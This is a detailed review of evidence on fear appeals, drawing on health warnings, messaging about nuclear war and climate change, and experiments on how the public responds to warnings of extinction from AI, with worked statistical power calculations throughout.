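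They came closest to finding a circumstance in which frightening messages backfire when they tested terror management theory. The theory predicts a backfire when a message mentions death and asks people to give up something that supports their self-esteem. In the 18 samples of this kind, the average effect was −0.11, the only negative average for any type of message in their analysis, although the interval (−0.41 to 0.18) included zero. Three of the samples came from a pair of experiments on drink-driving. In the first, with 45 people strongly committed to drinking and driving, those who saw the more frightening message had much more favourable attitudes to drink-driving than the comparison group (d = −1.07). In the second, the message backfired among committed drivers after a delay (−1.17) but not immediately (0.12), as the theory predicts. However, each of those two figures comes from only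 25 people, and in two studies by other researchers, men who took pride in their driving moved slightly in the recommended direction.

Mentioning death may weaken a message even if it doesn't reverse its effect. When researchers measured the outcome on the same day, messages containing the word "death" had an average effect of 0.16, against 0.34 for other messages. Tannenbaum and colleagues counted these as equal because the two confidence intervals overlap slightly, but that test is stricter than the usual one. The difference of 0.18 has a standard error of about 0.08, so it would be statistically significant by the usual test. However, the messages were tested in different studies, which also differed in topic and audience. Extinction warnings can't avoid the subject of death, so they may be less effective too.

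The most direct evidence on low efficacy comes from experiments that tested the same threat with a convincing remedy and with a doubtful or missing one. The table shows some of these pairs from Tannenbaum and colleagues' data. Each figure is the effect of the more frightening message, with the number of people in brackets.

| Recommended action | Doubtful or missing remedy | Convincing remedy |
|---|---|---|
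| Seeking help for bulimia | −0.60 (22) | 1.40 (22) |
| Using condoms against HIV | −0.19 (30) | 0.76 (30) |
| Examining one's breasts for cancer | −0.19 (55) | 0.10 (55) |
| Quitting smoking | −0.01 (277) | 0.81 (278) |
| Taking exercise | 1.42 (40) | 1.22 (40) |

In four of the five pairs, frightening messages worked much better with a convincing remedy, and three of the figures for a doubtful or missing remedy are well below zero. But those three figures come from very small samples. With 22 people, the confidence interval for the bulimia study runs from about −1.5 to 0.3, so the message could have been very harmful or mildly useful. In the smoking study, by far the largest, the message without a convincing remedy had no effect.

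### Why the reviews disagree

Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, reached a more cautious conclusion than Tannenbaum and colleagues because they accepted much less evidence. They included only six studies, all experiments that varied threat and efficacy separately, in every combination, and then measured what people did. In these, a more threatening message changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (d = 0.31), and raising efficacy helped only when the threat was high (d = 0.71). Peters and colleagues advise using threatening messages only if a pilot study has shown that the campaign raises people's efficacy.

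One of the three researchers defended this strictness on the blog Sciencer (2016). According to the theory, fear works only in people who are confident that they can remove the threat, so a study that doesn't raise participants' confidence can't show whether fear works. His team thought earlier reviewers had found contradictions because they mixed such studies with sound ones.

The strict rule has an advantage because the experiments that Peters and colleagues accepted randomly assigned people to each combination. Tannenbaum and colleagues compared studies that happened to include an efficacy statement with studies that didn't, and they acknowledge that such comparisons are correlational. The two sets of studies may differ in many other ways. The drawback of the strict rule is that Peters and colleagues' whole conclusion rests on six studies.

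The reviewers also counted different outcomes. Peters and colleagues counted only behaviour, and their overall estimate for the effect of threat on it was 0.11, which they could not distinguish from zero. Attitudes and intentions are easier to change. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, reports that frightening messages generally improved both. Only one of the 54 studies recorded whether people were vaccinated. It showed people a flipchart about tetanus with or without a fear appeal, and vaccination rates were the same in both groups.

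Frightening people is easier than persuading them. Carey, McDermott and Sarma (2013), in *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior*, pooled experiments on road-safety messages and found a very large effect on fear (d of about 1.7). Yet in Tannenbaum and colleagues' data, the average persuasive effect of driving-safety messages was 0.11, with an interval that included zero.

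The dispute resumed in 2018, when Kok, Peters and colleagues published *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence*. They argued that frightening people changes their behaviour only under "specific, rare circumstances", and drew seven published replies. In one of these, *What constitutes evidence that fear appeals have positive effects on health behaviour?*, John Malouff summarises their argument as the claims that no convincing experiment shows that fear works without high self-efficacy, and that smokers have little confidence that they can quit.

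Tannenbaum and colleagues' average of 0.21 for messages without an efficacy statement may not refute the first step, though it seems to, because people may already have confidence in a remedy that the message omits. Someone who reads a frightening text about tetanus probably already knows that there is a vaccine and that she can get it. Both groups could therefore be right, since fear may work without an efficacy statement only when people already trust the remedy.

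### Why the interaction is hard to detect

Witte's model predicts an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of threat depends on efficacy. Meta-analysts disagree about whether it exists. Witte and Allen's own data fitted the additive model better. A 2007 meta-analysis by Natascha de Hoog and colleagues estimated interactions of 0.09 to 0.14, none statistically significant, while Peters and colleagues found a clear one. Bigsby and Albarracín pooled 19 comparisons in which experimenters had varied efficacy information, and found that it strengthened frightening messages by 0.79. But they used only the groups that saw the more frightening message, so they could not show that the information helped less when the message was mild, as an interaction requires.

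Part of the problem is arithmetic. Suppose that an experimenter randomly divides 1,200 people into four groups of 300, which read a strong or weak threat with a convincing or doubtful remedy. To estimate the overall effect of threat, she compares the 600 people who read the strong version with the 600 who read the weak one. To estimate the interaction, she has to calculate the effect of threat twice, once for each remedy, and subtract one from the other. Each calculation uses only 300 people on each side, and the errors of both add up. In standard deviations,

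standard error of the main effect = √(1/600 + 1/600) ≈ 0.06

standard error of the interaction = √(1/300 + 1/300 + 1/300 + 1/300) ≈ 0.12

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so she would need four times as many people, or 4,800, to estimate the interaction as precisely as the main effect.

Suppose the true effects of threat were 0.43 with a convincing remedy and 0.21 with a doubtful one, as in Tannenbaum and colleagues' averages. The difference between them, the interaction, would be 0.22, which is less than two standard errors, so the experimenter would miss it slightly more than half the time. She would almost certainly detect the overall effect of threat, and might wrongly conclude that fear works equally well whether the remedy is convincing or doubtful. If the effects were 0.31 and zero, as Peters and colleagues found, she would detect the interaction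 about three times in four.

An interaction also doesn't establish a backfire, because the effect of threat can depend on the remedy without ever being negative, as in both of these examples. To test for a backfire, the experimenter has to analyze the 600 people who read about the doubtful remedy separately. For an 80% chance of detecting a backfire of d = −0.1, she would need about 3,100 people in that half of the experiment and 6,300 altogether, whereas the smoking study in the table had 555.

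Newer experiments have also had too few participants to detect small effects reliably. In an online health course, Moussaoui and colleagues showed some participants only videos about disease, while others also got practical advice, either before or after the videos. They found no significant differences in people's intentions. They had planned to detect a medium-sized effect, with at least 64 people in each group. To reliably detect a difference of 0.22 standard deviations, they would have needed about 325 per group.

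In *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions*, Hominski and Lin (2026) gave 440 American students messages to read about human papillomavirus, which can cause cancer. One group read only facts, another read facts followed by a threat, and a third read facts, a threat and then a hopeful ending. Among the unvaccinated students, intentions to get the vaccine did not differ significantly between the groups. The messages also did not produce significantly different emotions in the sample as a whole, so the experiment is a poor test of the effects of fear.

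### What carries over to warnings about AI

The health evidence gives some reason to expect that an alarming message about AI will persuade people slightly, and that a believable statement about the remedy will help. The effect will probably be smaller than the overall averages. In Tannenbaum and colleagues' data, university students, who made up most of the samples, responded more strongly (0.34) than the general population (0.14). Environmental and social issues are closer to AI policy than smoking or cancer, but estimates for them differ. Tannenbaum and colleagues report an average of 0.24, whereas Bigsby and Albarracín, who left out attitudes, report 0.06, the lowest for any of their topics.

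Most of the studies were also short. In about four fifths of Tannenbaum and colleagues' samples, researchers measured the outcome on the same day as the message, so they could hardly have seen people grow numb to repeated warnings or slowly lose hope, which is what critics of extinction warnings fear.

The health warnings mostly recommended things people could do for themselves, and some of these were very easy. Messages that asked people to do something once, such as get a vaccination, had an average effect of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for messages that asked for repeated action. Signing a petition for AI regulation is similar to a one-time action, while campaigning for years is more like a repeated one.

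Health warnings also tend to come from doctors and public agencies, which people have some reason to trust. In one experiment on women's health, a frightening message had an effect of 0.25 when it came from a credible source and 0.06 when it came from a less credible one. With 134 women in each condition, the difference could easily be due to chance. But if it is real, it matters for warnings by executives whose companies sell AI.

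There is little strict evidence that fear backfires when people doubt the remedy, and the larger samples suggest that it has no effect in that case. This is only partly reassuring for campaigners on AI risk. People who read a health warning without a remedy can often think of one themselves, but few readers of an extinction warning already know of a treaty or law that they expect to work. They are more like the people in the health experiments who doubted the remedy, the group on which researchers have the least data.

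## Evidence from warnings about nuclear war and climate change

Nuclear war and climate change are the closest comparisons for warnings of extinction from AI. As with AI, the harm is collective, the remedy is mostly political, and one person's action changes very little. Campaigners on both issues have argued for decades about whether frightening people helps.

### Nuclear war and psychic numbing

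In the early 1980s Helen Caldicott, an Australian paediatrician, was a hero of the American movement against nuclear weapons. Her standard speech described what a small warhead would do if it exploded where her audience was sitting. Activists called these speeches "bombing runs", and thousands had joined the movement after hearing one. But by 1984 Jane Wales, the director of Caldicott's own organisation, Physicians for Social Responsibility, thought their time had passed. One evening someone had interrupted the speech to say that the audience already knew all that, and to ask what they could do.

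*Scared stiff*, by the communication researchers Peter Sandman and JoAnn Valenti (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1986), argued that most Americans were "psychically numbed" to nuclear war, rather than indifferent to it or terrified of it. The phrase came from Robert Jay Lifton, a psychiatrist who had studied survivors of Hiroshima. On this account, constant fear of nuclear war is unbearable, so people work at not feeling it. That effort leaves them little energy for politics, and another frightening speech deepens the numbness.

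Sandman and Valenti knew that experiments on health warnings pointed to the opposite conclusion. They replied that experimenters nearly always start with people who care little about a danger and try to make them care more, for example by describing house fires graphically to persuade them to buy a smoke alarm. For ethical reasons, hardly anyone has tested fear appeals on people who are already very afraid, and Sandman and Valenti argued that such appeals are no use to them.

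They also thought activists were poor judges of which messages work, because those who praised frightening speeches had mostly never been numb, and their activism kept their fear manageable. The same speech might have been intolerable to others in the audience. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect something similar of people who work on AI safety, who were moved by early warnings of mortal danger and may wrongly expect everyone else to be.

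Like fear control in general, numbness is hard to observe. Someone who says they rarely worry about nuclear war may be suppressing their fear, or they may just rarely think about it. Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, compares the average American to a friend of hers who has a one-in-three chance of dying of cancer. The friend admits to fear when asked and otherwise gets on with her life, which some people call bravery and others call denial.

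Fiske reviewed more than 50 studies of attitudes to nuclear war, going back to 1945. In one local survey, people put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at about a third, and in another at about a half. About 70% of Americans rated their own chances of surviving one as poor, up from about 40% in the 1950s, but people seldom worried about it. About 77% supported a mutual freeze on nuclear arms, yet most never wrote a letter, signed a petition or gave money. Fiske didn't find this very surprising, since most people do little in politics beyond voting, and she saw no evidence that they expected their actions to have any effect. Their inaction can be explained without emotional numbness, though such numbness may exist.

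Antinuclear activists differed from everyone else mainly in thinking about nuclear war far more often and in believing that citizens working together could prevent it. They didn't expect to survive one. Survivalists, who built shelters and stored food, believed that a war could not be prevented but that they could live through it, and they reported little worry. Activists sometimes reported more worry but less hopelessness than the general public. This suggests that people can be afraid and still act as long as they think action can work, but the direction of cause is unclear. Sandman and Valenti point out that taking part in a campaign can create hope as well as result from it.

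Some people were fatalistic about nuclear war without seeming to despair. One group of researchers identified "altruistic fatalists", who thought that war was quite possible and that nobody could prevent it, but that they should work for the good of humanity in the meantime. These people reported little anxiety, so a researcher who looked for fatalism by measuring distress would have missed them.

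Hope also had problems as a basis for a movement. Sandman and Valenti say the nuclear freeze campaign attracted millions of new activists in 1982 because it offered a believable way out. By 1985, many of them no longer believed in the freeze, and some had become inactive again.

### What *The Day After* changed

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on the United States. About 100 million people watched it, according to *'Remember! It's Only a Movie!'* (Overpeck, 2012). Officials, peace groups, supporters of higher defence spending and therapists argued about the film before it aired, and many observers expected it to turn the public against nuclear weapons. Researchers conducted dozens of studies of its effects, making it the best-documented case of a mass audience being warned about the end of civilisation.

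The film did not change people's views on nuclear policy, according to more than a dozen papers cited by Fiske. The papers drew on national, local and classroom samples, who were asked different questions at intervals from minutes to months after the broadcast. Researchers who had studied a film about Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1970 found that it made viewers more anxious and less keen to survive a nuclear war, but did not change their policy views.

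Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, surveyed random national samples by telephone before and after the broadcast that evening. They also examined what people then sent to the White House, Congress, ABC and antinuclear groups, and found no new movement against nuclear weapons. The one surprise was a gain for President Reagan, whose arms build-up the peace movement opposed. They interpreted this as Americans rallying round the flag. The broadcast did not backfire in its effect on opinion about weapons, but the outcome is unlikely to have been what antinuclear campaigners hoped for.

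People did think about nuclear war more often for several weeks, including those who had not seen the film, so the publicity probably mattered at least as much as the film itself. They also became more pessimistic about food, shelter and medical care after an attack, and about whether anyone could rebuild the country. Some called antinuclear groups, mostly to ask for information.

Steyaert (1985) predicted that the television film *The Day After* would make viewers less willing to act against nuclear war, because it would frighten them without offering a clear way to remove the danger. Schofield and Pavelchak's *Fallout From The Day After* (1989) partly supported this prediction. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. In the second survey, people felt less able to help prevent a nuclear war, thought they were less likely to survive one, and had less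 desire to survive. Schofield and Pavelchak called these reactions "depressive". Yet the same respondents, especially those who had watched the film, were more likely to say they intended to take part in antinuclear activities.

This does not fit well with Witte's model, in which more threat and less efficacy should make people less willing to act. It is also the closest thing to a real case of a warning that makes people feel both more helpless and more willing to help. The evidence is shaky, though. Fiske, who had read earlier papers by the same two researchers, reported essentially no effect on people's sense of political efficacy. Viewers had chosen to watch, and the publicity reached every group of Americans, so there was no clean comparison group. People who say they intend to act also may not do so, and Fiske reported no flood of letters or calls to politicians.

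The film may have left policy views unchanged partly because most Americans already supported a mutual freeze, which left little room for an increase, and partly because it did not argue for any policy. A warning that ends by calling for a particular law might have more effect. Still, the film gives little support to the hope that a vivid enough depiction of catastrophe will change opinion by itself. Trippenbach and colleagues say it changed public opinion and policy on nuclear weapons, but the surveys show only that it made the issue more salient.

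If *The Day After* affected policy, it may have done so through a single viewer, Ronald Reagan. In The Open University's *The Day After 40 years on*, a historian quotes Reagan's diary, in which he wrote that the film was "very effective and left me greatly depressed". From that autumn, Reagan took a more conciliatory line towards Moscow. The historian warns against crediting the film for this, because he thinks it mostly reflected the mood of the time. Still, the story fits the view that blunt talk of catastrophe works better on politicians than on voters.

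### Dire messages about climate change

Much of the case against gloomy climate messages goes back to Feinberg and Willer (2011). *Apocalypse Soon?* proposes that many people need to believe that the world is just, orderly and stable. News that global warming will devastate innocent people contradicts this belief, and people can protect the belief by doubting the news.

In one of two experiments, people read a text about the dire consequences of global warming that presented the problem as either solvable or unsolvable. Among those who believed strongly in a just world, the unsolvable version increased scepticism about climate change and the solvable version reduced it. People with a weak belief in a just world did not show this pattern.

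In the other experiment, described in Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*, Feinberg and Willer asked 45 people recruited online to unscramble sentences. Half got sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", and half got sentences in which justice often fails. Those nudged towards believing in justice were then 29% more sceptical about climate change than the others, and 21% less willing to reduce their carbon footprint.

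Forty-five people are very few. With 22 in one group and 23 in the other,

standard error of d = √(1/22 + 1/23) ≈ 0.30

so only a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations or more would count as statistically significant. That is twice the average effect that Tannenbaum and colleagues found for frightening messages. If the true effect were smaller, an experiment of this size could detect it only by overestimating it. The experiment also varied people's belief in justice and not the message, so it can't show that a dire message made anyone more sceptical than no message would have.

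Feinberg and Willer came to share some of these doubts and did not treat their 2011 result as settled. *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (2021), which they wrote with Abeles and another colleague, called the original studies underpowered, meaning too small to be reliable, and proposed a set of replications with 6,860 participants.

Some of the same researchers later tested climate messages more widely in *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026). They first ran five replications of three highly cited strategies, with 3,216 people, and found limited evidence that these strategies persuade. They then tested the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six shifted several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, but none increased donations to environmental causes.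 The effects differed little between the parties, which counts against the idea that a message that persuades one party will repel the other, although party is not the same thing as belief in a just world.

In *How to Talk About Climate Change Across Political Divides* (Reinhart and Pobis, 2026), Voelkel compares such messages to a session of physical therapy, which does some good but does not permanently fix the problem. If the best-known messages in the field move people by four points at most, a very large effect from a sentence puzzle deserves suspicion.

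Findings in favour of fear appeals have not held up any better. In *Emotional Appeals, Climate Change, and Young Adults*, Skurka, Romero-Canyas and colleagues repeated a 2018 experiment in which a threatening climate message had made young adults see more risk and feel more inclined towards activism. They used the same materials and a similar sample but found neither effect.

*Fear Won't Do It* (O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole, 2009) reports two studies of climate images and icons. Frightening ones were good at catching people's attention but generally bad at getting them personally engaged. *The Day After* had a roughly similar effect, drawing attention but producing little else. But a person can feel no personal connection to climate change and still vote for a carbon tax, so the climate finding is more relevant to recruiting activists than to winning support for a law.

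The strongest evidence comes from *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), which compared eleven messages and exercises with a control group in 63 countries. *The International Climate Psychology Collaboration*, which describes the data, reports that 59,508 eligible people took part between July 2022 and July 2023. With nearly 5,000 people in each of the twelve groups, the standard error was about 0.02, so the researchers could detect effects far too small for any of the earlier experiments to pick up.

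One of the eleven messages stressed the dire consequences of climate change. Anthropocene Magazine's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024) reports that it raised people's willingness to share climate information on social media by 12%, more than any other message. But it lowered support for climate policy among sceptics. It also reduced tree planting across the whole sample. Participants could have real trees planted by working through a tedious number-checking task, and those who had read this message did less of it.

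These are backfires in the strict sense, because the experiment was randomised and had a control group. An average across all participants can hide a drop like the one among sceptics. In an essay on the website Resilience, members of the team suggest that people who think everyone is doomed see no point in making an effort, so they post about doom instead. That may be right, but less tree planting doesn't by itself show that people had lost hope. Upsetting reading might also leave them tired, or in no mood for a dull task. None of the other ten interventions increased tree planting either, so short messages of any kind seem to do little to get people to make an effort. The intervention that most increased belief in climate change raised it by only 2.3%.

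If extinction warnings have the same effects as this one, they should spread well online, do little to get supporters to put in effort, and lose some goodwill among people who already doubt the danger. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what a campaign lacks. A campaign about an unknown issue may need attention badly enough to accept the losses.

### How common climate fatalism is

Estimates of climate fatalism vary widely with the question asked. YouGov's *Americans are more likely to think climate change will be harmful to the world than to them personally* reports that only 9% of Americans think it is already too late to avoid the worst effects. Across the 31 countries in Ipsos' *People and Climate Change 2026* (2026), about half of people reject the idea that it is too late, and 52% disagree that changing their behaviour is pointless. The rest include people with no firm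 view, so not all of them are fatalists.

Questions about governments get much gloomier answers. In Muhlenberg College's *National Survey on Energy and the Environment Key Findings Report, Fall 2025*, only 35% of Americans thought that governments would manage to prevent the worst damage from climate change. Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (2026) found that about six in ten expect the United States and other countries to do too little. The Pew question doesn't measure fatalism, because a person may be sure that a treaty would work and also sure that governments won't sign it.

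This kind of pessimism does not seem to weaken support for policy. The share of Democrats who expect countries to do too little rose from 51% in 2022 to 69% in 2026, yet 87% of Democrats say the federal government is doing too little. At least 56% of Democrats must therefore hold both views (69 + 87 − 100 = 56). These figures don't show that pessimism makes people more demanding, because Pew Research Center notes that the Trump administration has been dismantling climate policy, which would make Democrats both more pessimistic and more dissatisfied.

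More Americans worry about global warming than act on it. In the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University's *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), 66% of Americans say they are at least somewhat worried about global warming, but 69% rarely or never discuss it with family and friends, and only 29% say they have rewarded a climate-friendly company by buying from it in the past year. Fiske saw the same gap between worry and action over nuclear war forty years earlier. Fatalism can't be the main reason for the climate gap if only one American in eleven thinks it is too late. A more likely reason is that people feel their own contribution is trivial. Among Americans who see some harm from climate change, Pew Research Center found that far fewer think ordinary people can make a big difference than think large companies or the federal government can. But these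 surveys are snapshots, and researchers would have to follow the same people for years to find out whether those who lose hope then stop acting.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that *The Day After* is a bad guide to AI because its audience already knew what nuclear weapons do. Pictures of Hiroshima were familiar, and in 1983 many millions of people still remembered cities ruined in the Second World War. Climate change is part of ordinary experience too. In the Yale and George Mason survey, 46% of Americans say they have personally felt the effects of global warming. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, so readers can dismiss an extinction warning more easily. The nuclear and climate studies may therefore understate how often people will dismiss warnings about AI.

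The difference is smaller than it sounds, however. Fiske found that Americans in the 1980s mostly pictured nuclear war in the abstract, and thought of wrecked buildings more than injured people, even though they knew about Hiroshima. Few of them had seen a bombed city. Knowing facts doesn't automatically make them vivid, and the people who did have detailed images of nuclear war were disproportionately activists.

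People have also had less time to form opinions about AI. By 1983 Americans had had almost forty years to form views on nuclear weapons. Views on climate change divide by party, with 87% of Democrats but only 31% of Republicans saying the government does too little. Fiske thought that a film could not shift policy preferences because they come from lifelong values and membership of social groups. Fewer people have settled their views on AI in this way, so a warning might change their minds more than these studies suggest, in either direction.

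The biggest difference is who gives the warnings. Doctors, peace campaigners and scientists led the warnings about nuclear war and climate change. ABC had a commercial interest in *The Day After*, which it showed during a sweeps week, when networks compete for ratings, but it didn't sell the weapons the film warned about. Many warnings about extinction from AI come from executives whose companies are building the technology, and none of the nuclear or climate studies can show how audiences react to warnings from such people.

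Sandman and Valenti suggested anger as one remedy for numbness. They thought that anger at the people responsible for the arms race freed activists from fear and guilt and gave them energy to act. Caldicott could direct her listeners' anger at the governments that built the warheads. This remedy is harder to apply when a chief executive warns about his own product, because he can direct the anger only at himself, and listeners who are angry with him may not believe the warning.

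## Experiments and message tests with AI warnings

Fears about nuclear war and climate change are at best a rough guide to fears about AI, so experiments that show people warnings about AI itself provide more useful evidence. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. They tested the common complaint that extinction warnings draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and job losses.

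Hoes and Gilardi randomly divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with their opening lines, about either AI as a threat to humanity's survival, its present harms or its benefits. The fourth, a control group, read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in content but not in tone. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

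On average, people who read the doomsday headlines rated AI as slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe than the control group did, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. When Hoes and Gilardi repeated the question on a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the difference was 0.31, but it was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. They needed this correction because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if all of them were false, about 69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5 would pass the usual 5% threshold by luck.

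The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, that concern rose by 0.18 points, perhaps because any bad news about AI makes people warier of it in general. In the second, people who had read about doomsday thought present harms would matter less (by 0.42 points out of ten) but were more likely (by 0.36), though neither result was significant after the correction. Neither difference reappeared in the third and largest experiment. Hoes concludes in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present ones. The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* uses the experiments to argue that different worries about AI don't compete. That may be true of survey respondents but not of institutions.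 The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that talk of extinction could still divert funding, expertise or regulators' attention.

In every group, people thought AI was less likely to cause a catastrophe than to cause present harms, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. This is odd if they took extinction literally. They may have rated both near the top of the scale, or they may not have pictured extinction.

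Of the four reactions, these ratings are relevant only to dismissal, and only indirectly, because a person can think a catastrophe unlikely without dismissing it as something from a film. Hoes and Gilardi also asked about AI policy, a petition for responsible AI development and how powerful AI seems. The last question is relevant to the charge that extinction warnings advertise AI products. But their article reports only the ratings of what AI can do, how likely it is and how much it would matter, so it doesn't show whether the headlines increased or reduced support for regulation.

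### Warnings about less extreme harms

An experiment in *Science Communication* (2025) did ask about regulation, although its warning was much milder. In May 2024, about 3,000 Americans read either a mock news article about AI's benefits, one about its risks, or only a one-sentence definition of AI. The roughly 400-word article about risks covered jobs, health care, public safety and education. It warned, for example, that students might no longer learn to write.

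People who read an article about the risks expected AI to have worse effects on society than the control group did, by 0.80 points on a seven-point scale. They also considered federal regulation more important, by 0.21 points. The article therefore did not backfire, but it changed beliefs about AI almost four times as much as views on regulation, perhaps partly because many people already favoured regulation.

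Readers of the article also became less confident, by 0.22 points, that science can overcome almost any problem. Campaigners who want AI companies to slow down may welcome this, and readers did agree more strongly that scientists should understand the possible problems before releasing more AI. But anyone who hopes that researchers will find a way to make AI safe has to believe that science can solve hard problems. Confidence in science was the experiment's closest measure of fatalism, and it moved slightly in the direction that critics of alarming messages would predict.

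A design flaw makes these figures less certain. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to skim. After all exclusions, 877 people remained in the group that read about risks and 1,330 in the control group. The remaining readers may have been more patient or more interested in AI than the control group, so the two groups may have differed before anyone read anything.

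A single sentence about extinction can have some effect. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* describes a survey in which some Americans read that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". Of these, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of people who read no message and 59% of those who read a hopeful sentence. Some participants also saw pictures, including menacing AIs from films, but the pictures made no difference to their opinions. This is mild evidence against the view that reminding people of science fiction discredits a warning.

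Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested whether a warning makes people act. In October and early November 2024, they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. A control group of 3,304 read nothing, and the others each read one of three short speeches by an invented politician. In the pessimistic speech, he warned that AI and automation would destroy jobs and worsen working conditions, and promised to protect workers. In the optimistic speech, he predicted new jobs and promised to promote the technology. The balanced speech combined the two. Those who read a speech had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing.

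In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign one of three petitions on the website Change.org. The pessimistic speech raised the first figure by 6.7 percentage points but had no significant effect on the second. It was read by 2,650 people, so the standard error of a difference in willingness to sign is roughly

√(0.45 × 0.55/3,304 + 0.45 × 0.55/2,650) ≈ 0.013

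or 1.3 percentage points. Chance alone could therefore shift the result by about 2.5 points either way, and the experiment could have missed a small gain or a small backfire. The optimistic and balanced speeches lowered willingness by 3 and 3.5 points. The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, is accurate for those two speeches but not for the warning.

Participants could then follow a link to sign an actual petition. About 43% of the whole sample had said they would sign, but only about 3% did. Just over half of the signatures went to the balanced petition, 36% to the pessimistic one and 12% to the optimistic one. Battiston and colleagues can't trace signatures back to the speeches, so nobody knows whether the warning led more people to sign. The low number of signatures does show that stated intentions are a poor measure of whether people will act, and most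 of the evidence on AI messages consists of stated intentions and opinions.

The pessimistic speech increased concern about job losses mostly among people who were initially optimistic about AI. This counts against the idea that people defend their existing views when a warning threatens them, because the optimists would then have changed their views least. The effects also did not differ significantly by political ideology. But none of the speeches made people think their own jobs were in greater danger, and American householders had reacted similarly to radon.

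The effect on policy views also seems to have been brief. When Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they found no remaining differences between the groups. The smaller sample made differences harder to detect, and Donald Trump's election and the collapse of the German government had occurred in the meantime. Still, campaigners can't assume that one speech will change people's minds for long.

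### An hour with Nate Soares

Unlike the participants in these experiments, an audience at Harvard on 11 March 2026 heard a sustained argument that AI will kill everyone. Nate Soares spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for about 13 minutes, spent 35 minutes in conversation with the physicist Greg Kestin, who put counterarguments to him, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what the audience thought before and after.

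About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed both surveys. On average, these 89 put the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power at 50.5% beforehand and 56.9% afterwards. The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%. How people's estimates of the risk changed depended on how much they had already heard about the subject:

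| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 |
| Moderate | 31 | 12 | 3 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 |
| Expert | 10 | 0 | 2 |

Of the fifteen people with a little familiarity, nine (60%) raised their estimate and none lowered it. Because the sample is so small, the 95% confidence interval for the share who raised it runs from about 32% to 84%, and the true share who lower it could still be nearly one in five.

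The audience was also unusual. People chose to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and before the talk they already rated the risk at three times the 16% that AI researchers gave on average in a 2023 survey. The study had no control group. Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the study, so people who had just listened to him may have felt pressure to agree, although the survey was anonymous. Another 40 people filled in the first survey but not the second. If some of them left because they found the talk absurd or upsetting, the study missed people on whom the talk backfired.

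Kestin and Soares calculate that the overall pattern is 3,734 times more likely if people tended to move upwards than if they were equally likely to move either way. This makes chance a poor explanation, but it doesn't help distinguish persuasion from social pressure or from sceptics leaving early.

In answering the survey's question about risk, people also had to assume that AI companies would go "largely unimpeded by external intervention". Someone who answered 90% might have been sure either that a treaty would prevent the disaster or that nothing would. The survey therefore measured belief in the danger but not fatalism, and it included no question about support for any particular law.

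A less committed audience may be harder to persuade. PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly* describes a survey of about 570 people. Those who read arguments for AI risk together with counterarguments lowered their estimates of the risk more often than they raised them. The counterarguments were meant to lower the estimates, so this isn't a backfire. When participants read the arguments alone, their estimates rose by an average of only 1.3%. The Harvard audience also heard counterarguments but moved towards Soares, perhaps because of who they were or because an hour in person is more persuasive than a few paragraphs on a screen.

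### What a best-worst ranking can show

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues asked Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The respondents ranked extinction last of six themes. The study used *best-worst choice*, also called maximum difference scaling.

Each person saw 15 screens, each with four of the 18 messages chosen at random, and picked the best and the worst of the four. That makes 15 × 4 = 60 places on the screens, so each person saw each message about 60 ÷ 18 ≈ 3.3 times. Across all 1,063 people, each message appeared about 3,500 times. A simple way to score a message is

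score = (times picked as best − times picked as worst) ÷ times shown

If people picked a message as best 700 times and as worst 1,050 times, it would score (700 − 1,050) ÷ 3,500 = −0.1.

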